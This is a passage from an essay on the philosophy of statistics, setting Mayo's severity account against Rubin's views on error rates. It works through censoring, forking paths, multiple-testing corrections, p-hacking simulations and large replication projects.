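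The engineer ends his protest with "Next you'll be asking about my oscilloscope!" His intentions do matter at one point, since the original analysis would have stood if he had meant to wait for the repair.

Berger and Wolpert side with the engineer. If a tube's true voltage is 87, the chance of reading 87 is the same whether or not the meter stops at 100. The limit affects only readings that would have been above 100, which the meter records as 100. The data contain no such readings, so the likelihood function is the same as it would be for an unlimited meter. Berger and Wolpert generalize this as the *Censoring Principle*, under which a mechanism that might have hidden data can be ignored if it hid none. Pratt first told the story in a discussion of Birnbaum's 1962 paper, and Birnbaum hinted in his reply at replacing the conditionality principle with one about irrelevant censoring.

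The rule also covers data that the mechanism did hide, as long as another mechanism would have hidden the same data. Suppose one cancer study follows its patients for ten years, and another follows its patients until a certain number have died. If that number is reached in the tenth year, both studies have the same dates of death and the same list of survivors. Berger and Wolpert observe that standard methods tend to treat the two studies differently, just as they do with the two fly-catching plans.

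The statistician has reason to worry, because a 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of repetitions, whatever that average is. If the true average were 110 volts and only the low meter worked, nearly every reading would be 100, and the usual interval would miss the true average almost every time. Mayo's exemption for breakdowns does not help the engineer either, because it covers only failures that have nothing to do with the results. This failure would have mattered only if the readings had been high.

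For the claims that these data support, though, the effect is tiny. With 25 tubes, as in Berger and Wolpert's version, and the spread of 4 volts treated as known, the standard error is 0.8 volts. If the true average were exactly 89, the limit on the meter would lower the average reading by about 0.004 volts. The claim that the true average is below 89 has a severity of 0.99 with or without the second meter.

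The statistician can even keep his original interval and its guarantee. He just needs to decide that he would have reported only a lower limit for the true average if any reading had been 100. He would calculate that limit in the usual way, treating those readings as exactly 100. The limit could only be lower than the one from two working meters, so his intervals would contain the true average at least as often as before. Because none of his readings reached 100, the engineer gets the interval he was first given.

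This settles the practical dispute but not the philosophical one. The broken meter no longer matters, but the 95% now depends on what the *statistician* would have done with readings that nobody took. A Bayesian doesn't need that commitment, and neither does Rubin, who takes the assumptions of the reported test as given when defining error rates.

### Switching for fit or for significance

The researcher who planned to fit a straight line, and then fitted one to the logarithms instead, really did make a choice. She used *regression*, which relates one quantity, y, to another, x, and tests whether the slope of the line differs from zero. Logarithms suit quantities for which doubling x always multiplies y by the same factor.

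Mayo and Cox, whose paper *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* is the basis for this case, ask for a correction only if she switched to get a significant result. If she switched because the points lay closer to a straight line after she took logarithms, or because their scatter was more even, "no allowance for selection seems needed". The better model gives some reassurance that the p-value is relevant.

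There is a mathematical reason for treating these differently. If the assumptions of a regression hold, the shape of the scatter around the line is statistically independent of the test of the slope. A researcher who judges the line by that shape is therefore not choosing a significant result in disguise. But this is true only of some ways of judging fit. Many researchers use R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. With n data points and one x,

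R² = t² / (t² + n − 2)

where t is the slope divided by its standard error. For a given number of points, the model with the higher R² always has the larger t and the smaller p-value. Someone who chooses by R² is choosing by significance, whatever she believes she is doing.

Rubin's objection concerned a case where taking logarithms both improves the fit and gives a more significant result, so the data cannot show why the researcher switched to them. From such data, an auditor could not distinguish a researcher who switches only for a better-shaped scatter from one who switches only for a smaller p-value.

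| How the logarithms compare with the original line | Model chosen for fit | Model chosen for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit, smaller p-value | Logarithms | Logarithms |
| Better fit, larger p-value | Logarithms | Original |
| Worse fit, smaller p-value | Original | Logarithms |
| Worse fit, larger p-value | Original | Original |

Rubin's case is the top row, where the two researchers do the same thing. Their error rates differ because they would have acted differently in the two middle rows. If x and y are unrelated, the researcher who chooses for fit rejects that null hypothesis about 5% of the time. The one who chooses for significance rejects it up to 9.75% of the time, though the true figure would be lower because both tests use the same data. A third researcher might switch to the logarithms only when they were better on both fit and significance. If the logarithms fit better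 half the time, her rate is at most about 7.4%.

The auditor therefore needs to know the researcher's rule, not her feelings. A researcher may want a significant result and still have an error rate of 5%, if a protocol or a strict colleague would have made her choose the model by its fit. In that sense Mayo can say that motives don't matter. But Rubin is right that two researchers with the same data, calculations and published report can have different error rates because of something about the researchers. On his own approach, both have an error rate of 5%, since both report one test of the model with logarithms.

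Readers who can get the data can avoid this problem by checking which model has the better-shaped scatter and using the p-value from that model. They are then choosing by fit, whatever rule the researcher followed. This works only if they would have seen the data anyway and the researcher did not limit their options. If she had also tried square roots and reciprocals but mentioned only logarithms, readers would be choosing from a list she had already narrowed.

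There is the same doubt about why the experimenter pooled his second treatment with the control group. Berger and Wolpert think he may well have planned to, since only ten patients received that treatment. They do not claim that a Bayesian can ignore his explanation, because it may affect the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. They prefer to account for the doubt in the prior and keep it out of the likelihood function.

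### Analyses that other data would have prompted

In the regression case, a suspicious reader can imagine that the researchers ran a second test and didn't report it. The noise-blast team glanced at its data and then tested only loudness, so it has no unreported test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". They wrote in 2013, in words Rubin quotes, that having many possible analyses can be a problem "even when there is no 'fishing expedition' or 'p-hacking'".

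If the two scores are independent and the team always tests the one with the larger difference (in standard errors), it will reject a true null hypothesis 9.75% of the time. A team that runs both tests and hides the worse one has the same error rate. Someone who judges by actions alone would have to assign an error rate of 5% to the honest team and 9.75% to the dishonest one, even though both would publish the same results from any given data. The approach that fits Mayo's account of severity assigns 9.75% to both teams. Rubin assigns 5% to both, because each reports one test. A follower of the likelihood principle would not count tests, but would want to see the figures for duration as well as loudness, since both are part of the data.

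The forks are easy to count when there are only two scores, but Rubin argues that in real research the number of tests, k, is unknown. He makes the same argument about plans that researchers may change. The researcher who removed an outlier reached significance on her second attempt, but with another sample she might have needed five. He thinks this is a problem even for Mayo's honest hunter. If she explores freely and reports all twenty tests, readers know how many she ran on this sample but not how many she would have run on others.

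Mayo answers with her rule that severity is low when nobody can compute the error rate. Rubin objects that this rule would assign low severity to much careful exploratory work as well as careless work.

Both of them may be giving k too much weight. The formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k describes a researcher who follows all k paths and keeps the best result. A researcher at a fork follows one path, and her error rate is an average:

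error rate = the sum, over all paths, of (chance of taking the path) × (chance of rejecting on that path)

If a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of rejection on every path, the average is 5% however many paths there are, so nobody has to list them. The rate goes up when the researcher tends to take a path in the samples where it leads to a significant result, as the noise-blast team does.

Researchers can prevent this without knowing what surprises to expect. Suppose a colleague hides which participants heard which version of the treatment. The researcher decides which participants to exclude, which score to use and whether to take logarithms, and only then sees the groups. If participants were assigned at random and the treatment does nothing, the group labels have no connection with the scores, so none of her decisions can favour a difference between the groups. Her error rate would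 still be 5% even if she would have decided differently, and unpredictably, with other data. This answers Rubin for experiments that allow such blinding, but it does not help someone who has already seen which group did better.

### What counts as a repetition

Every error rate in these cases refers to imagined repetitions of an experiment, so it depends on what has to stay the same in each repetition. Mayo defines error probabilities over "a long series of trials of this experiment". According to Rubin, Fisher thought such definitions failed in science because they assume that researchers know which features of an experiment matter. Popper similarly argued that a single experiment has so many properties that nobody can tell "just by inspection" which of them define it.

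Livengood mentions a possible case in which a man tries to repeat a woman's experiment on laboratory rats. He follows her procedure, unaware that rodents find male experimenters more stressful, and so performs a different experiment from the one he chose. Her plan, her report and any auditor's list of what she did would all have left out her sex. If a repetition has to share everything that matters with the original, then neither her intentions nor her paper settles what would count as repeating her study.

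Fisher responded by tying the inference to the sample in hand. He imagined a population that, as far as anyone knows, resembles the sample "in all relevant respects", though it may contain groups for which the conclusion will turn out to be wrong. A researcher who chose Welch's test because of the sample can then ignore Student's test, because Welch's is appropriate for the imagined population. In Neyman and Pearson's theory, researchers instead repeatedly draw samples from a population that they have fully specified, and some of those samples may lead them to a different test. The statistician Erich Lehmann thought that this disagreement "seems to lie at the heart" of the cases where the two theories recommend different tests. Mayo borrows something from Fisher when she proposes to look only at the experiment that took place, but she still asks how that experiment would perform with other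 samples, and Rubin reintroduces the forks at that step.

Popper defined a test's imagined repetitions by whatever the researcher publicly specifies, and Rubin follows him. This definition always determines which test was run, but the answer changes with the wording of the report. If a researcher deletes the sentence saying that she removed outliers, the set of repetitions changes, although the study is the same.

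Rubin reports that Mayo does not see the choice of repetitions as a difficulty for her approach. She can defend that view by appealing to the test's purpose. If the purpose is to rule out chance, the test's description should include the features that, if changed, would change how often the procedure rejects a true null hypothesis. These include a habit of stopping at the first significant result, but not the colour of an experimenter's shoes. The sex of the person handling the rats is normally not one of them either, provided the same person handles both groups, though it may matter a great deal to whether the finding holds elsewhere.

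The criterion identifies which facts to look for, but sometimes those facts don't exist. Sally and her colleague may have had no idea how they would have settled an argument, in which case an auditor can report only a range from 0.043 to 0.060, which includes values on both sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. The range is far wider for an experimenter who tested after every observation and stopped at the tenth, when the result became significant, without having thought about how long she would go on. Her error rate is 19%, by Armitage's figures, if she would have stopped there anyway, and 100% if she would have continued until she got a significant result.

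## Which error rate bears on the reported claim

Mayo and Rubin would still disagree about a researcher who kept complete records and would have followed the same procedure whatever the data. They would agree on how often her whole procedure rejects a true null hypothesis, and on how often the single test in her report does, but not on which rate matters to someone deciding whether to believe the report.

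### A thousand teams

Suppose a thousand research teams each run 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold, and all 20,000 null hypotheses are true. Each team publishes the result with its smallest p-value if that value is 0.05 or less, and never mentions the other 19 tests.

About 1,000 of the 20,000 tests (5%) will be significant. A team has no significant result with probability 0.95^20, or 0.358, so about 358 teams have nothing to publish and 642 publish a paper. The chance that a team's smallest p-value is 0.01 or less is

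1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

so about 182 of the papers report a result that many readers would find convincing. The table compares these teams with teams that plan a single test, and with teams that search but apply Bonferroni's correction.

| | One planned test | Smallest of 20, uncorrected | Smallest of 20, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that publish | 50 | 642 | 49 |
| Papers with an uncorrected p-value of 0.01 or less | 10 | 182 | 49 |
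| Published findings that are false | all | all | all |

Mayo and Rubin can both accept every number here. The bottom row is the same in each column because, when there are no effects to find, every significant result is a mistake, however carefully the team obtained it. Hunting raises the number of published mistakes from 50 to 642.

They can also agree about what repeating the studies would show. If other laboratories repeat the 642 published tests on new participants, about 32 of them (5%) will be significant, half in the original direction. If the original teams repeat their whole search, about 64% of them will again find a significant result to publish, though usually about a different outcome. Mayo means repeating the search when she warns that a hunter's 5% will mislead anyone who repeats the study, whereas Rubin means repeating the reported test when he defends the 5%.

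### Twenty athletes, or one athlete tested twenty times

Rubin accuses Mayo of a *fallacy of division*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. If a team had a 64% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of its 20 null hypotheses, it doesn't follow that it had a 64% chance of wrongly rejecting the thirteenth. In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, Rubin grants that running more tests makes at least one error more likely, but denies that it makes an error more likely on any given test. He lists Fisher, Rothman and the statisticians John Tukey and Stephen Senn among those who agree. He also refuses to call the 64% a Type I error rate, because he says it does not describe the rejection of any particular hypothesis.

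His analogy is a drug test. If officials test 20 athletes and announce only the positive result they find, their search does not change how well the test worked on that athlete.

The example of the thousand teams supports him on this point. A team that plans to test only the thirteenth outcome will publish a false claim about it 5% of the time. A team that tests all 20 and reports the one with the smallest p-value will publish a false claim about the thirteenth only 3.2% of the time, because that outcome's p-value must be the smallest as well as below 0.05.

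Mayo answers that nobody chose the thirteenth outcome in advance, so the error rate has to describe the method that produced the report. In *Tour III Auditing*, she cites a legal reference manual in which David Kaye and David Freedman compare ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin with ten heads in a row somewhere in a few thousand tosses. A fair coin has about a one in a thousand chance of landing heads on all of its first ten tosses, but about a 62% chance of landing heads ten times in a row somewhere in 2,000 tosses.

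Whether the search should worry a reader depends on what the 20 tests have in common. We can see this by changing the drug test slightly. Suppose one athlete in ten takes a banned drug, and the test comes back positive for 80% of those who do and 5% of those who don't.

If officials test 20,000 athletes once each, catching 1,600 of the 2,000 drug-takers and wrongly accusing 900 of the 18,000 others, 36% of the accused are innocent. That share is the same whether they test the athletes in batches of 20 or one at a time, and whether or not they announce the negative results.

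Now suppose they take samples from only 1,000 athletes, test each sample up to 20 times, and accuse the athlete if any test is positive. They will catch nearly all of the 100 drug-takers but also accuse 577 of the 900 others, if the tests err independently. 85% of the accused are now innocent.

Twenty tests of clean samples have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, whether officials test 20 athletes once each or one athlete 20 times. An accused athlete who was tested once can ignore that figure, but it is the best defence available to one who was tested 20 times.

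Testing 20 hypotheses whose truth has no bearing on one another is like testing 20 athletes. The share of false findings among the significant results doesn't depend on the number of tests. Publishing only the smallest p-value doesn't raise that share, because smaller p-values more often come from real effects. But a drug company that tries 20 ways of showing that its drug works is testing one athlete over and over. Testing each colour of jelly bean for an effect on the skin is like testing separate athletes if different dyes act in different ways, but like retesting one athlete if any effect comes from the sugar.

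Mayo's account allows for this difference, because she says the cases needing correction tend to involve a related group of hypotheses, such as the effects of one drug. Rubin can also accept the 85%, but he would attribute it to a mistaken substantive claim, because the officials hid negative results that counted against it. They still disagree about whether the reported test was a good one. Mayo says hunting leaves the thirteenth hypothesis poorly tested, while Rubin says its own test, with its own 5% error rate, determines how well tested it is. Rubin's 5% is correct for each test, but it is almost useless for judging an athlete whom the officials tested 20 times.

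### What a correction allows a researcher to claim

Goeman wants to control the familywise rate even when the 20 hypotheses are separate. If a researcher keeps the strong form of the rate at 5%, at least 95% of studies done this way will contain no false positive claims, however many of the hypotheses are true. Goeman thinks the jelly bean cartoon is a clear case for this guarantee, since the scientists had found no effect of jelly beans overall before they tested the colours. He points out that a false finding about mauve jelly beans gets far more attention than a missed effect of purple ones, which stays buried in the results section.

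Rubin replies that Goeman commits the fallacy of division too. In his example, a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. The p-values are 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. She divides the 0.05 threshold by three to get 0.017 and concludes that men and women differ only on biology. Rubin calls this an *inconsistent correction*. He thinks the correction lets her say only that they differ on at least one of the three subjects, and that she should test biology at 0.05 if she wants to make a claim about it.

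This reply is mistaken because a low error rate for the family does imply a low rate for each member, even though a high rate for the family does not imply a high rate for each member. If there is at most a 5% chance that anyone in a house has flu, there is at most a 5% chance that a particular resident has it. Similarly, the correction limits the chance of wrongly claiming any difference to 5%, so the chance of wrongly claiming one on biology is also at most 5%, and the researcher may name biology.

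Rubin's better argument is that correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold has only about a 41% chance at 0.0025, the corrected threshold for 20 tests. Someone who cares about each hypothesis separately would miss many real effects for the sake of a guarantee about the whole set.

A researcher who reports 20 independent, uncorrected tests of true null hypotheses has a 5% chance of being wrong on each test and a 64% chance of being wrong at least once. The expected number of false findings, which statisticians call the *per family error rate*, is one. A doctor who wants to know about one drug needs the 5% figure, while an editor who wants issues with no false claims needs the 64% figure.

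### Which tests belong together

The familywise rate also requires somebody to decide which tests to count. At the 0.05 level, a p-value of 0.01 is significant after Bonferroni's correction in a family of five tests but not in a family of six. If a family is all the tests in one paper, a researcher can weaken the correction by splitting her results between two papers. If it is every test she ever runs, her threshold gets stricter throughout her career.

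Some epidemiologists avoid the problem by not correcting. Rothman argued against adjustment in 1990. Steven Goodman complained in 1999 that statisticians adjust p-values because of "considerations that have nothing to do with the data". In 2013, Rothman, Timothy Lash and Nathan Schachtman wrote, for a case that went to the US Supreme Court, that scientists had reached no consensus on "whether, when, or how" to adjust. Andrew Frane, a critic of this tradition, found that authors increasingly cite Rothman's paper and a 1998 paper by Thomas Perneger to justify not correcting their results. His examples include an earlier paper by Rubin.

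Rubin and Mayo both use the subject matter to decide which hypotheses belong together. Rubin would group the three political attitudes in his study of women and men, and leave out attitudes to pizza. Mayo looks for related hypotheses. They would often form the same groups, but Rubin then counts only the tests that the researcher used for the reported claim.

The case of the athletes suggests a more definite rule, which is to count together all the tests that could have led to the same claim. In a study of infant training, for example, Sewell compared breast-fed with bottle-fed children on 46 measures of personality and found no significant differences. He also compared children weaned gradually with children weaned abruptly on the same measures and found two significant differences. If weaning has no effect and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one significant result among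 46 is 91%. Anyone who would claim that weaning matters because of a difference on any one measure should therefore count all 46 weaning tests, but has no reason to count the breast-feeding tests. Anyone making a claim about Freudian advice in general would have to count both sets.

To apply this rule, we have to know what the researcher would have claimed if the results had been different, which Rubin's approach was supposed to make unnecessary. But readers can often infer this from what she wants them to believe. A company that advertises a drug based on one outcome would almost certainly have advertised it based on another.

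### What the simulations measure

Simulations of p-hacking usually examine many tests of one sample. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn generated 15,000 random samples with no true effect and 20 observations in each condition. They then counted how often a researcher with some freedom in analysing a sample would find at least one analysis significant at 0.05.

| What the researcher was free to do | False positive rate |
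|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test failed | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The first rate is lower than the 14.3% expected from three independent tests, because each outcome is correlated with the average. All four freedoms combined give about the same rate as 18 independent tests, although each is an ordinary, defensible decision.

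Rubin replies that nobody makes the joint claim these rates belong to. His reply rests on his view that a claim like "the study's effect was significant" is too abstract to be scientifically useful. But the imaginary researcher's analyses all compare the same treatments, and she would take a significant result from any of them as evidence that the treatment does something. The 60.7% therefore matters to anyone who wants to know whether the treatment does anything. Rubin is right that it isn't the error rate of a particular analysis. It also isn't the share of published findings that are false, because it shows what a researcher could do with these freedoms, not how many researchers use them.

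How much p-hacking raises the false positive rate depends on the strategy and the data. Angelika Stefan and Felix Schönbrodt (2023) compiled 12 strategies, such as removing outliers and choosing control variables, and simulated their effects on that rate. With a more realistic correlation of 0.5 among each team's 20 outcomes, about 420 of the thousand teams would publish instead of 642.

### What large replication projects found

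If hidden selection fills journals with flukes, those findings should disappear when other researchers repeat the studies. In the newest large test, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans beforehand, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

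The replication was significant and showed the same pattern as the original for 151 of the claims (55%), or for 49% of the papers when every paper counts equally. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Thirteen ways of defining success gave rates between 29% and 75%, so the figure of about half depends partly on the definition.

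Earlier projects found much the same. In Many Labs 2 (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology findings and got a significant result in the same direction for 15 of them. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and did so for 36%. Tyner and colleagues report that across several such projects, about half of the well-powered replications succeeded, and the effects were about half as large as the originals.

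Mayo describes a *paradox of replication*, in which critics say that small p-values are too easy to get, yet replicators who register their analyses find them hard to get. Her explanation is that the original researchers could hunt for small p-values, which registration kept the replicators from doing.

Rubin expects Type I errors to cause some failed replications, but no more than the nominal rate implies. He attributes the rest to *hidden moderators*, which are unnoticed differences between the original study and the replication. Both results can then be correct, because the effect exists in the original setting but not in the new one.

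Rubin's argument about the nominal rate does not work, though. He expects a field's Type I error rate to be close to its conventional threshold, but that rate covers all the tests that researchers run, and replicators choose from the published ones. Tyner and colleagues examined every claim in a sample of 200 papers and found that 90% were significant. Even without hunting for significance, the share of false findings in such a collection can be far above 5%, as it was among the athletes whom the officials tested once.

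For the same reason, a replication rate of 55% does not prove that Mayo is right. Suppose every replication of a real effect succeeds, and a replication of a false finding succeeds 2.5% of the time by chance. Honest researchers who run one test per claim, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, would produce a 55% replication rate if only about 7% of the claims they tested were true. Researchers who made 20 independent attempts to confirm each claim would produce the same rate if about 43% were true. The rate would also be 55% if every original finding was real but 45% of them depended on something that the replicators unknowingly changed.

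A 55% replication rate is not obviously bad, either. Rubin points out in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* that nobody knows the best rate, since scientists who tested only safe ideas would replicate nearly everything and learn little. In six projects that asked people to predict the results, they expected about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin thinks scientists should lower their expectations as well as try to raise the rate.

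### Selection or hidden differences

Tyner and colleagues did not test why replications failed, but they found that the effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers. If hidden differences between the studies were the whole explanation, we would expect the effect to be larger about as often as smaller. Some kind of selection must therefore have occurred, unless researchers had adjusted their original studies to bring out the effect. This selection could happen without p-hacking, because journals that publish mainly significant results will favour studies that overestimated the effect by chance, even if each researcher ran a single planned test.

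Another figure fits Rubin's view better. In 24 of the 274 replications, the result was significant in the opposite direction. If the null hypotheses had all been exactly true, chance would have produced only about seven such results. Some of these effects may have differed between the original and replication settings. Another possible explanation is Meehl's point that everything correlates with everything. A small study can get the direction of a tiny real correlation wrong, and a larger replication can then detect the right one. The replications had a median of 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original studies.

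Comparing replications that collected new data with those that used existing data does not settle the matter either. Replications succeeded for 48% of papers when they used new data and 51% when they used existing data. Replications in business and psychology mostly collected new data, and those in education and sociology mostly used existing data, so the comparison does not separate differences between the methods from differences between the fields.

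Many Labs 2 tested hidden differences more directly. Klein and his colleagues ran each study on about 60 of 125 samples, which were drawn from 36 countries and territories. An effect that failed to replicate because it exists only in some places should have varied between samples. Only one of the effects that were close to zero overall varied significantly. This is the best evidence here against explaining most failures by differences in place or population, but it can't rule out a difference that all the samples shared, such as the time that had passed since the original study.

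A better comparison would keep the setting the same and change only the freedom to select. Each team could recruit twice as many people as it needs, randomly split them into two halves, and set aside the data from one. It would analyse the other half however it liked and choose a finding to report, and somebody else would then run exactly that test on the held-out half. Both halves would have the same population, materials and date, so hidden moderators could not explain a failure to replicate. If the thousand teams did this, only about 16 of their 642 findings would be significant in the same direction in the held-out half. If Rubin is right about most failures, findings should usually replicate in the held-out half and fail only when a different laboratory repeats the study.

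A finding could fail in the locked half because of hunting or because ordinary luck had made it significant, so the organisers would also need a second group of teams. They could give both groups the same questions, chosen at random from one list, and require one group to register a single analysis for each. Both groups would report only significant findings. If findings from the teams that were free to choose their analyses failed more often in the locked half, the extra failures would be due to hunting. Tyner and colleagues could not make this comparison because they started from already published papers.
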